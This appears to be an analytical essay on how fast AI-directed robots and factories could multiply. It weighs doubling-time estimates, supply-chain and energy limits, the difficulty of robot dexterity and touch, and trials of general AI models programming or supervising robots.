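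The estimates for workers and firms compare the best with the average. In one study of mostly manual jobs, the very best workers would produce about 1.6 times the average if performance follows a bell curve. Multiplying the factors probably overstates the gain, because well-run firms do better partly because they have good workers, and doubling the number of workers requires more machines and materials. But this stage doesn't require capable robots. If builders directed by AI finished chip factories sooner, some of the physical limits on AI would ease before robots could handle unfamiliar objects well.

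In the second stage, robots and other machines would gradually take over the physical work until factories run without people. The factories would reproduce as a network, with some making parts for the machines in others, rather than each robot copying itself. Many of the first robots might be humanoid because existing equipment suits human bodies, but later designs wouldn't have to be.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things at the scale of atoms. Smaller things can reproduce faster, partly because they have more surface area relative to their volume and so take in materials faster for their weight. Some bacteria populations double in hours, and populations of fruit flies, which have brains, can double in days. Davidson and Hadshar take this as a sign that machines might eventually double in days or weeks, though they concede that fruit flies may be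 too simple to rebuild an economy. Nanotechnology is the most speculative stage, and the estimates of yearly doubling don't depend on it.

### How long the first doubling would take

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first robot doubling time in two ways, assuming today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control the machines. The first method asks how long factories take to produce their own value:

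doubling time = value of the physical capital / value it adds each year

American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of capital, which gives a doubling time of 2.1 years. The note gives these totals in billions, which must be a mistake, since all private capital in the United States is worth about $27 trillion. Its summary table also inverts the ratio of capital to value added, though its worked examples use the correct ratio. Better management by AI might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, so Davidson and Hadshar estimate roughly a year or less.

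The second method divides the cost of a robot by the yearly value of its work. (The table has this ratio inverted too.) An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and did twice as much per hour would produce $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in 100,000 / 240,000 = 0.42 years, or five months.

That doubling time is too short, because a robot's price today includes only a small part of the cost of the factory, which the owner might spread over ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, new factories would have to pay for themselves in one year, and that part of the price would rise tenfold. Factories also take one to two years to build. Davidson and Hadshar think these problems largely disappear at a doubling time of about two years. They then halve the cost, assuming AI replaces expensive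 human designers and managers, and again get a doubling time of about a year or less. They trust this method less than the first.

The result depends heavily on how much work the robot does. A robot four times slower than a person, a typical speed in early 2026, would do about 35 hours of human work a week if it ran 20 hours a day, seven days a week. At the same wage, it would take almost three years to pay for itself, before any of the corrections. The five-month figure therefore applies to a robot that nobody can build yet. Davidson and Hadshar are also inconsistent about the first doubling time. They estimate around a year in the main text but "a few years" in the appendix, where they point out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years.

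### Counting the whole supply chain

A robot factory can't double its output for long if the suppliers of steel and electricity don't grow too. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, deals with this by using input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. If an economy grows steadily and nobody consumes anything, the output of each industry has to cover the materials that other industries use up, the replacement of worn-out equipment, and new equipment:

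x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the output of every industry, A, D and K are tables of the materials, replacements and equipment needed per unit of output, and g is the growth rate. For example, an invented economy with one product uses half its output as materials and a tenth to replace worn-out machines, and it needs 70 cents' worth of machines for every dollar of yearly output. Then g = (1 − 0.5 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 0.57, and output doubles every 1.2 years.

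In *AI industrial takeoff part 1*, Binder uses real data and finds a doubling time of between nine months and 1.2 years, allowing for construction delays, poorer ores, and the cost of robots and computers. If people consume some of the output, the doubling time rises to between 1.2 and 2.2 years. Both ranges assume that factories run much longer hours than they do now.

Today's economy would need time to reach that pace, because it makes many consumer goods and services and comparatively few machines and metals. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* calculates the fastest transition that maintains current consumption. Machinery and metals double within months, but energy production takes about four years to double, then about two more to double again. In a simpler version of the model, investing 13% of output in automated production doubles the economy in about five years. Investing only 0.1%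 still doubles it in about twelve years, because the automated part grows by reinvesting its own output.

All these calculations start from the day when machines can do every necessary job. They are good evidence that growth could be fast after that, but we can't use them to predict when that day will come.

### How fast growth could accelerate

The estimates so far hold technology fixed. If robots became cheaper as companies made more of them, each doubling could take less time than the one before. Engineers describe falling costs with an experience curve, in which cost drops by the same percentage every time total production doubles. If it takes n doublings to halve the cost, then

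cost after k doublings = starting cost × 2^(−k/n)

If halving the cost takes three doublings (n = 3), each doubling cuts it by about 21%. Davidson and Hadshar assume that robots twice as easy to make will multiply twice as fast. They have no trustworthy data on robots, so they look at other industries. Halving the cost takes 1 to 2.5 doublings in hardware, 2 to 10 in energy and about 3 in the economy as a whole. It takes only 0.2 for computer chips, which they treat as an exception. They settle on a range of 1 to 5 doublings for robots.

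Suppose the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the last three take nine months. After 5.25 years there are 2⁹ = 512 times as many robots. The same arithmetic gives very different results for other values of n:

| Doublings before the doubling time halves | Time to multiply the stock 512 times | Length of the next doubling |
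|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 years | 17 hours |
| 3 | 5.25 years | About 6 weeks |
| 5 | 7 years | 6 months |
| It never halves | 9 years | 1 year |

These numbers follow from the assumptions and aren't forecasts. The growth in the first three rows must eventually slow, because if the doubling time kept halving after every n doublings, the number of robots would become infinite after 2n years.

Davidson and Hadshar extend the curve from the fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots made so far to about 10¹⁴, the number that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power. With n = 3, the doubling time would fall to a few hours by the end of that billion-fold increase. But unlike humanoid robots, mines, smelters and power stations don't start from almost nothing. Davidson and Hadshar think world energy use could rise by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If the same curve applied, an expansion of that size would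 cut a one-year doubling time to between two and five weeks. The two acknowledge that any equipment whose cost falls more slowly could hold back the rest.

The evidence for the curves is also weaker than the formula suggests. Two of the estimates, including the one for the whole economy, are based on research spending, not units produced, so they apply only if research on robots doubles along with the number of robots. Costs may have fallen for reasons unrelated to production, in which case making more robots would lower costs less. However, the number of robots can double every year without an experience curve. Even in the last row of the table, it grows 512-fold in nine years.

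### How more chips and energy would affect AI

Robots that built and ran chip factories would give developers more chips for training. Forethought adds that AI systems trained on those chips could design better robots, which would build more chip factories. If there was enough electricity, the extra chips would also let developers run more experiments and more simultaneous copies of an AI researcher.

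In the formula that related the speed of software research to labour and compute, a hundred times as much research labour made progress 3.9 times as fast when ρ = −0.4. With three doublings of compute as well, the formula gives progress about 21 times as fast as today. More physical production could therefore speed up research a great deal if a shortage of compute were holding back a large supply of AI researchers.

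Yearly doubling would be slower than the present growth in the supply of AI chips, though, which is about 3.3-fold a year. The supply grows that fast partly because chip companies and data centres take a growing share of the world's money, factories and electricity, and that share can't grow indefinitely. For example, an industry that made up 1% of the economy could grow at most a hundredfold by taking over the rest, unless it became more efficient. At 3.3-fold a year, this would take about four years. Robots would help mainly by making the whole economy larger, which would raise that limit.

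The electricity supply could delay this. Energy was the slowest of the important sectors in Binder's transition, and data centres could outbid other users only while they needed a small share of the electricity.

Chip factories might be a more serious obstacle. Some readers of Binder's first article argued that these factories would limit growth because they are so complex and slow to build. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an economy needs, and that companies could compensate for long delays by building more factories at once. But he hadn't studied the industry in detail, and he conceded that his data might obscure the problem by including chips in a broader category. This uncertainty matters more for AI than any other in the model, because doubling steel production wouldn't help training if chip production didn't grow.

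### Factories take time to build

When an economy grows quickly, a slow construction project is expensive, because the materials in it could have been producing something else. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* shows how this limits growth. If equipment would grow at rate r without delays, and each new piece takes L years to start working, the actual rate g satisfies

g = r × e^(−gL)

With r = 0.8 and a construction delay of half a year, doubling takes 14 months, compared with 10 months without the delay. If better technology made the equipment ten times as productive, doubling would take three and a half months with the delay and one month without it. Increases in productivity therefore help less and less unless construction speeds up too.

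Physical production could probably speed up to some extent. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, and robots could work through the night. Companies could also choose cheap machines that wear out quickly. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow about a billionfold during the life of a machine built to last 30 years, so most of that durability would be worth very little. Older methods might also come back. A steel mill from 1947 needed more workers but less machinery for each ton of steel, which would be an advantage if robots made labour cheap. With such changes, Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months without any new technology. But the faster construction times in this estimate exclude the time companies now spend on permits and other regulation.

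### Materials and energy could run short

Davidson and Hadshar doubt that shortages of raw materials will stop growth, because they never have before. Companies have found substitutes, used less, or learned to mine poorer deposits. This history is only partly reassuring, since it comes from economies that grew by a few per cent a year and had decades to adjust.

Binder's first article examines the metals one by one. Copper is the hardest common metal to supply. The average ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% now, so miners process roughly four times as much rock for each ton of copper. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and machines would require mining about as much copper as has ever been mined. For an economy ten times as large, copper mining would need about 3.3 times as much equipment per ton, and the ore would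 be approaching a grade below which extraction becomes vastly more expensive. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, though motors would need to be somewhat larger and cables thicker. Mining is only about 1% of economic output, so even large increases in its cost slow growth only a little.

Oil is harder to replace. Building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Binder calculates that an economy running on solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would take closer to two years than one to double at today's costs. The final limit is heat. According to Davidson and Hadshar, Earth would become uninhabitable if people produced much more energy than it receives from the sun.

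### People might refuse

People might not want an industrial explosion, which would cover a lot of land with mines, factories and power stations. A reader of Binder's series asked who would buy a new car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is only three or four doublings. For production to keep doubling much beyond that, people would have to want new kinds of goods, or governments would have to want something else, such as weapons.

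Using some of the factories' output for consumption wouldn't by itself prevent fast growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of automated factories that could double every two years if they made nothing but more factories. If a quarter of them made other things instead, the number of factories would still double about every two and a half years.

Laws could have a larger effect. Binder expects them to slow growth but not stop it, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be richer and militarily stronger than those that didn't. This is plausible over several decades, but less so for any particular year or place. Local opposition has already led American developers to cancel data centre projects. An Effective Altruism Forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses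 show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

### If some tasks stay manual

Most economists expect far slower growth, mainly because they doubt that machines will take over every task. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI would add no more than 0.9% to American output over ten years. Binder objects that Acemoglu essentially assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities.

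Jones and Tonetti, in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, allow for continuing progress but assume that production has weak links, tasks that limit total output because doing more of other tasks can't easily make up for them. In an early version of their model, automation makes output only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would be if growth didn't accelerate. They call these figures very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate the rate of automation. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, a rate that would double output in under six years. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), considers even this too slow and expects at least 30%, because automation could come sooner.

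Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. Better machines for the old tasks would have contributed little. By the same reasoning, robots that could do many new physical tasks might be worth much more than faster versions of today's factory arms. But Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

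Economists who assume full automation come closer to Davidson and Hadshar. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses a scenario by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which automation takes 20 years and growth rises from about 2% to 18% a year, enough to double output in just over four years. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) suggests that growth could approach 20 to 30% a year once human labour no longer limits it. These rates are much lower than yearly doubling, but they refer to the monetary value of total economic output. Binder counts physical goods and avoids converting them to money, because goods that machines made in huge quantities would become very cheap. Steel production could double every year while the value of the whole economy grew much more slowly.

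Binder also answers the problem of weak links by arguing that workers whose jobs disappear can move to the tasks that machines can't do. If people are still needed for one task in 20, moving everyone to that task provides 20 times as much labour for it, and production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of people. In general, if a share m of the work stays manual, production can grow at most 1/m-fold, which is fivefold if m is a fifth and twofold if m is a half. This assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining jobs, which is reasonable for unpacking boxes but less so for repairing the machines in a chip factory.

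How long physical tasks stay manual is therefore crucial, but economic models can't determine it. In a numerical example in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), machines take over physical work about 80 years after cognitive work. But the example assumes that computing power grows only about 22% a year. If it grew 3.3-fold a year, as the supply of AI chips does now, the same calculation would give a gap of about 13 years. The example also assumes that an hour of physical work takes 10²¹ operations, about 280 times the estimate Binder uses for a human brain.

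## The view that physical work will stay slow

Some people who have built or written about robots for years expect most physical work to stay manual for decades, because robot hands are hard to build and train and a robot that works in a demonstration may be far from one a business can afford to run. If they are right, AI could transform software while mines, building sites and chip factories still move at the pace of their human workers.

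### What touch contributes

Brooks (2025), in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, points out that researchers have been trying to make robots handle objects for over 65 years. The most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. Many later hands have jointed fingers like a person's, but Brooks says none has been strong and durable enough for industrial work.

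He illustrates the value of touch with two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She can still see the match, feel it with the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles, but she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

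The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some respond to gentle indentation, which lets a person feel shape and texture. Others detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, so the person can tighten their grip before dropping it.

A camera records very little of what a hand feels. A video of a hand lifting an egg might look almost the same as one of a hand lifting a painted steel copy, although the forces are very different. When Brooks wrote the essay, the humanoid makers Figure and Tesla had announced that they would train their robots on videos of people at work. Teleoperation has a similar weakness, since the operator usually feels little or nothing of what the robot touches.

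Neural networks learned to handle speech, images and language from large amounts of data, but Brooks argues that engineers had first put the data into a suitable form. Speech software typically cuts sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and separates the frequencies, using techniques that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs. Image networks keep neighbouring pixels together and look for the same pattern everywhere, a design inspired by research on the brains of cats and monkeys. Language models learn from writing, which people invented to store language. But nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back, so developers don't know what form touch data should take.

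This is a good reason not to assume that the earlier successes will be repeated, but it doesn't prove that robots need touch data. Researchers also expected that a machine would need experience of the world to master language, and Brooks acknowledges that language models didn't need it.

### Turning a key without feeling it

The household challenge directly tested this argument, and Physical Intelligence's robots turned a key and spread peanut butter using only cameras. Benjie Holson, who created the challenge and works with Brooks at Robust.AI, had expected keys and socks to require force sensing and hands with many fingers, but simple pincers were enough. Holson wrote, "I was wrong on all those counts," according to Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*.

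The result in Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) weakens the claim that delicate contact requires a sense of touch. It doesn't show that a robot can learn these skills by watching people, because the company collected hours of demonstrations on its own robots. A general vision-language model that received the same task training, but no earlier robot training, completed none of the tasks. This supports Brooks's view that robots need the right kind of data.

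Cameras also don't help when the object is out of sight. One reader of Brooks's essay mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and lives independently. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that nobody without touch could reach into a bag's inner pocket and pick out the right object. Holson agrees that this problem is unsolved. He told Scientific American that touch sensors are more expensive, more delicate and far less advanced than cameras.

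Roboticists in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) mostly take a middle position. Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, was surprised by how much robots can do when they learn only where to move, but she thinks they would probably need something more even if they had as much movement data as the internet has text. Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, doesn't see a future for useful autonomous humanoids without direct force control. A robot that lacks it can avoid damage by moving slowly, which helps explain why robots handle things so much more slowly than people.

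Developers have started adding touch sensors to robots. Figure's Helix 02 system, from early 2026, uses touch sensors and cameras in the robot's palms, and the company showed a robot performing 61 actions in four minutes without help. Engineers at Columbia University built pressure sensors that let a robot pick up eggs and grapes and turn a hex key in its hand, according to Columbia Magazine's *Robots Are Getting Touchy-Feely*. Brooks was probably right that touch matters, but his prediction of failure applies only to robots trained without it.

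### Fingers, motors and gearboxes

Better training might not be enough if robots' hands are inadequate. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* compares the 17,000 receptors in a human hand with 17 touch sensors in one robot hand and 94 in another. An average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand. NASA's Robonaut 2 hand could carry 9 kilograms, and the Shadow hand, which its maker calls the most advanced five-fingered robot hand, can carry 4.

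The sensor counts probably make the problem look worse than it is, since Physical Intelligence's robot turned a key with no touch sensors. Strength is harder to improve because an electric motor's torque rises in proportion to the current, while its heat rises with the square of the current. Doubling the torque therefore produces four times as much heat, and a finger has little room for a larger motor or for cooling.

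Engineers use gearboxes in robot fingers to trade speed for torque. A gearbox with a ratio of 100 multiplies the torque by about 100, but it also makes the motor's inertia 10,000 times as large for anything that pushes back on the finger. Such a finger hits objects hard, and friction in the gears makes it difficult to measure contact force from the motor's current. Sangbae Kim's group at MIT largely solved this problem for robot legs by using motors that need much less gearing, so that the current gives a good measure of force. Fingers are harder because electric motors work less well at small sizes.

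Cooling has also improved. The humanoid that ran a half marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds in April 2026, faster than the human record, had a liquid-cooling system. Its maker, Honor, suggested that the technology might later be useful in industry, according to PBS's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half marathon defeating the human world record* (2026). But its success in a long-legged running robot doesn't show that the same cooling would fit inside a robot's hand.

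Some limits come from the design of a particular robot's hand and don't apply to robots in general. Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and couldn't peel an orange without a tool. In April 2026, the Chinese company Xingdong Era claimed that its robot had peeled an orange by hand, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026).

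Experts disagree about how much the hardware matters. Russ Tedrake of MIT told Quanta Magazine that people who blame it are making excuses, because today's robots are very capable when a person operates them remotely. This is strong evidence that hardware isn't the obstacle for tasks people have done this way, but not for tasks that remote operators can't manage either. Instrumental's *Humanoids are Hitting the Factory Floor. Is the Technology There?* reports the roboticist Allison Okamura's view that robot hands need smaller, cheaper and more accurate motors and sensors.

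### Why new hardware needs physical trials

Inference Magazine argues that automating all human tasks would require a leap in hardware. It describes projects funded by ARIA, a British research agency, to explore what this might involve. One group is developing an artificial skin from a material that conducts more electricity when pressed. Others are working on artificial muscles driven by air or liquid, clutches that would let several joints share one gearbox, and a material that contracts when current runs through it but still needs a very high voltage.

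A very capable AI system could propose materials for a robot's skin, arrange the sensors and use simulation to rule out poor designs. Somebody would still have to make the skin and test whether it survives a month of hard use. Much of this laboratory work is manual, and Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science* describes start-ups that are only now trying to build robots flexible enough to do it.

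The delay depends on how many rounds of design and testing are needed. Suppose a new skin needs 20 successive designs, and each takes a month to make and a month to test, for a total of 40 months. If AI cut the number of designs to four, development would take eight months, and testing several designs at once could save more time. No amount of intelligence would cut it to a week, but trials of this length would delay robots by months or a few years. The delay would reach decades only if robots required a long series of inventions, each depending on the one before.

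Even a few years may be too pessimistic, because robots might not need radically new hardware. Most of the experts Quanta Magazine interviewed expected to need better hands and touch sensors, but none thought artificial muscles or similar breakthroughs were necessary.

### Why large walking robots are dangerous

Brooks also doubts that full-sized humanoids will soon work beside people. A walking person stores energy in the tendons and reuses it at the next step. Most current humanoids are stiff, and they recover their balance by moving their legs very quickly with powerful motors. If the robot falls anyway, a fast-moving metal leg can hit someone nearby.

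Humanoid robots quickly become more dangerous as their size increases, though small ones seem harmless. A robot twice as large in every dimension weighs eight times as much, so moving its limbs at the same speed takes eight times the energy. A fall releases about 16 times as much energy, because the greater weight also drops from twice the height. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized walking robot. He says he was once much too close to Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, when it fell.

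This claim has held up well. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* notes that the robot Digit has to work in partly separated areas for safety. Scientific American's *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive* reports that two robots beat Usain Bolt's 100-metre record at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, but most of the runners crashed into a padded wall at the end and one caught fire. A sprint is an extreme test, though, and robots can walk much more carefully in a warehouse.

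The danger matters most in homes, hospitals and shared workplaces. Robots on wheeled bases are less likely to fall, and in a factory without human workers they would not endanger anyone. Brooks himself expects plenty of robots within 15 years, many with wheels and simple grippers, which companies will still call humanoids. His argument therefore gives little reason to think that chip factories or power plants can't use robots until walking ones are safe.

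### From prototype to product

Even a safe and skilful robot has to be cheap enough to buy and repair. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who writes Understanding AI, debate how long this will take. Lee once visited a university campus where the company Starship was delivering lunches with robots, simple wheeled boxes that drove at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later the company had grown a lot, but the robots were still far from everywhere. Lee suspects that maintenance costs and low profits were responsible, though he isn't sure.

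Self-driving cars took a similar course. Lee says that ten years ago Waymo's software handled about 99% of situations correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Once the cars worked, the company still needed years to build up its fleet and get permits. He expects 10 to 20 years between the first humanoid with all the necessary abilities and the production of 100 million or more affordable ones.

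Lee's two examples are weak evidence about a whole technology, and both products had to operate on public streets, with their regulations and unpredictable traffic. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks control software limits robots more than their bodies do. If she is right, a software breakthrough could make many existing robots useful at once.

Repair is a more general problem. Suppose a million robots each break down once a week, and each repair takes a technician three hours. The owners would need 75,000 full-time technicians. If the robots broke down only twice a year, the owners would need fewer than 3,000. Robots could eventually do this work, but it is the kind of fiddly task they are worst at.

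Makers of humanoids publish little about breakdowns or repair costs. One of the more detailed accounts covers two Figure 02 robots that loaded sheet metal at a BMW plant in South Carolina for 11 months. They placed more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, or about seven months of full-time work for one person. The forearm, which packs motors and electronics into a small, hot space, failed most often. For the next model, Figure removed a circuit board and some moving cables from the forearm, so at least this fault had an ordinary engineering fix.

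According to Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025), Figure aimed to place 99% of parts correctly and to need no human help during a shift. At about 720 parts per ten-hour shift, a 99% success rate means about seven errors, which the robot would have had to correct by itself. Figure called hardware failures "minimal" but didn't say whether it had met the targets. The newer Figure 03 has since begun a more complex job at the plant, which suggests BMW found the trial worthwhile.

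Results from other factories vary widely. In March 2026, two Xiaomi humanoids fitted nuts on a car assembly line for three hours with a 90.2% success rate, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Real-Work Evidence Tracker*. At 76 seconds per cycle, that is about one failure every 13 minutes. The robot maker AGIBOT claims a success rate above 99.9% for loading tablet computers into test equipment, IIoT World reports. At 310 tablets an hour, that could mean a failure about every three hours, but one worker could look after many such robots.

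AGIBOT's success rate, if accurate, weakens the claim that humanoids can't be reliable at a narrow job. It doesn't by itself show that the robots make money, and Brooks predicted that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. FedEx's chief executive said in early 2026 that humanoids for loading trucks were still in the pilot stage. He also wanted them to have extra elbows, which suggests that the human shape isn't always best.

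### The last 1% of a job

Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of many jobs with specialised machines and hire people for the rest. A person might carry parts to a robot, unload a self-driving lorry, or crawl under a building to connect a cable. Employing someone for these tasks is often cheaper than building a robot that can do everything.

By Binder's arithmetic, production could still grow up to a hundredfold. But Lee points out that the remaining tasks arise in many different places. If a mine in Chile occasionally needs a person to make a repair, someone has to be at that mine, even if they spend most of the day waiting. Remote operation can help only when the robot's hands are good enough for the task and the hard part is deciding what to do. Automation could therefore save much less labour than the percentage of automated work suggests.

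Cotra replies that general-purpose robots could take over many of these leftover tasks at once, as language models did with coding, conversation and essays. Companies would have a strong incentive to try this in chip production, where demand is high. Lee thinks the people in chip factories mainly repair machines and supply knowledge that nobody has written down, so automating routine work there might add little. Neither knew how much physical factory work is already automated at TSMC, the leading maker of AI chips.

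Lee, whose median estimate for AI that needs no human workers is 50 years, also concedes that robots might not need human-quality hands. If robots were cheap and reliable enough, companies could redesign equipment around them, with bigger knobs for clumsy fingers. He would therefore take a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, as a sign that he was wrong.

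## Whether general AI models can make robots capable quickly

Sceptics expect robots to improve slowly because developers have to collect data, build better hands and test each machine in the real world. Much of this delay would disappear if a better general-purpose model could operate existing robots as soon as a company released it. By late 2026, researchers had directly tested whether general-purpose models could do this.

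### Steering a robot like a remote operator

Binder argues that an AI system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Some remote jobs, such as mechanical engineering and animation, require real-time control, spatial reasoning and predictions about how objects will behave. He also thinks robot hardware is good enough. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and people have since used remote control to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch.

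A reader of Inference Magazine similarly argued that because people learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in hours, an AI system that had gone through an intelligence explosion should learn at least as fast. It could then pilot robots directly, without anyone having to train a separate robot model first.

If "every remote job" includes operating robots remotely, Binder's conclusion is true almost by definition, but it doesn't help us predict when this will happen. AI might take over programming and AI research years before it can steer a robot arm well. His historical examples show that remote control is physically possible, but not that it is usually worth paying for, since he says it was worthwhile only when a person couldn't be present.

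One objection is that general models react too slowly. A humanoid's joints need hundreds to thousands of corrections a second to keep it upright. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) estimated that controlling the joints of their simulated legged robots in real time would take about 83 decisions a second. The general models they tested made one decision every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so they would need to be 200 to 400 times faster.

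But human operators can't react 83 times a second either. They tell the robot where to go or how to move its hands, and a separate controller keeps it balanced. A general model could use the same controller, or write a short program that runs at the necessary speed.

Robots' poor hands are a harder problem because they also limit people who operate robots remotely. Inference Magazine adds that developers can test a better AI researcher entirely on computers but have to test a better robot algorithm on real machines. These are good reasons to doubt that AI could quickly automate all physical work, but they matter less for the many tasks that people can already do by operating robots remotely.

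### Why better models have helped robots so little

Amelia Michael, who has written an analysis of frontier models and robotics, thinks new frontier models have had little effect on robots for two reasons. First, the vision-language models inside robot models are usually small. Physical Intelligence's π0 used one with 3 billion parameters, and Figure's Helix used one with 7 billion. Second, once such a model can reliably find an object, such as a cup on a table, a more intelligent one doesn't necessarily improve the robot's movements.

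Michael thinks this could change suddenly, in one of four ways:

- Frontier models could steer robots themselves, probably by making the higher-level decisions and leaving the fast corrections to smaller trained policies.
- They could build much more realistic simulations, for example by working out how friction behaves, so that policies would need little practice on real robots.
- They could infer enough missing information from existing videos of people to make those videos useful for training.
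- They could invent training methods that need less data.

None of these would necessarily require much new data from real robots. A robotics company might therefore make a lot of progress soon after the release of a new frontier model, in which case forecasts based on the growth of robot datasets would have been too pessimistic.

Michael concedes that the necessary information may not exist until somebody records it, which could take a lot of tedious teleoperation. She notes that coding agents had not yet dramatically accelerated robotics, though they were very useful in related fields. Her closest example of learning from video alone is a navigation skill at Figure, but the company seems to have recorded the videos for that purpose, and it built the underlying motion control from teleoperation and simulation.

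### A robot dog and a beach ball

In *Project Fetch* (2025), Anthropic first measured how much a general model helps people who know little about robots. It randomly split eight employees into two teams of four and gave each team a day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. The teams started with the manufacturer's handheld controller. They then had to connect their computers to the robot's camera and laser scanner, write a program to drive the robot, and finally make it fetch the ball by itself.

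The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot, since there were several ways to do this and some of the advice online was wrong. The other team gave up on the easiest method too soon and needed a hint from the organisers. That team wrote a control program faster, but its program was harder to use because it showed still images instead of live video.

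Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself. The team with Claude also nearly caused an accident by telling its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds towards a table less than five metres away. An organiser caught the robot and switched it off. The experiment had only two teams, and all participants used Claude every day at work, so it can't show how much other people would benefit.

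In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the programming tasks to do alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands. These are the results for the four tasks that both human teams had completed:

| Who did the tasks | Time | Code written in the whole experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude, August 2025 | 361 minutes | 1,136 lines |
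| Team with Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | 181 minutes | 10,309 lines |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, average of three trials | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1,045 lines |

Before the first experiment, Opus 4.1 had tried the tasks alone and couldn't even connect to the robot. Less than a year later, Opus 4.7 did them about 19 times faster than the team that had used Claude, but it still couldn't make the robot fetch the ball. Its program moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but didn't control it well enough to get it there. A researcher with more robotics experience was able to program the robot to fetch the ball.

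Project Fetch tested how well Claude could connect to a robot and program it. It did not test whether Claude could control the legs, because the manufacturer had already taught the robot to walk. But connecting and programming are part of what makes it expensive to put a robot to work in a new place, so a general model that does both in minutes could save customers a lot of time even before it handles objects well.

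### Driving the joints or supervising a controller

In July 2026, Berman and colleagues published tests of twelve general AI models on several kinds of robot, most of them simulated. A model could command the robot's movements directly, write a program to control it, train a policy by reinforcement learning, or supervise a policy that somebody else had trained. When a model controlled a legged robot directly, the researchers paused the simulation while the model produced its next command, so the tests didn't penalize slow responses.

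| Robot and task | How the model controlled it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, getting up from the floor | Direct commands, a program or a policy it trained | No model succeeded even once |
| Four-legged robot, keeping its balance | A program written by the model | The best models kept it balanced for nearly two seconds, about the length of the test |
| Four-legged robot, eleven navigation tasks | Speed and turning commands to a trained walking policy | The best model scored 54 out of 100 |
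| Arm, 40 kitchen tasks | Direct commands for the hand | Between 0 and 5.5% of 200 attempts succeeded |
| Arm, ten of the kitchen tasks | The same, with a cursor that gave the distance to a chosen point | The best model rose from 6% to 32% over 50 attempts |

The success rate on the kitchen tasks rose much further when a model supervised a trained vision-language-action policy. The policy proposed each movement, and the model could accept, change or replace it. But every model did worse than the policy alone, because the models often rejected movements that would have worked. The most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, did worse here than two older Claude models because it overrode the policy too often.

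The supervisors were more useful on three new tasks that the policy always failed by itself. Several models completed some of these, and Mythos Preview completed a significant share of its 36 attempts. A general model can therefore help a robot do some tasks that the robot's training didn't prepare it for.

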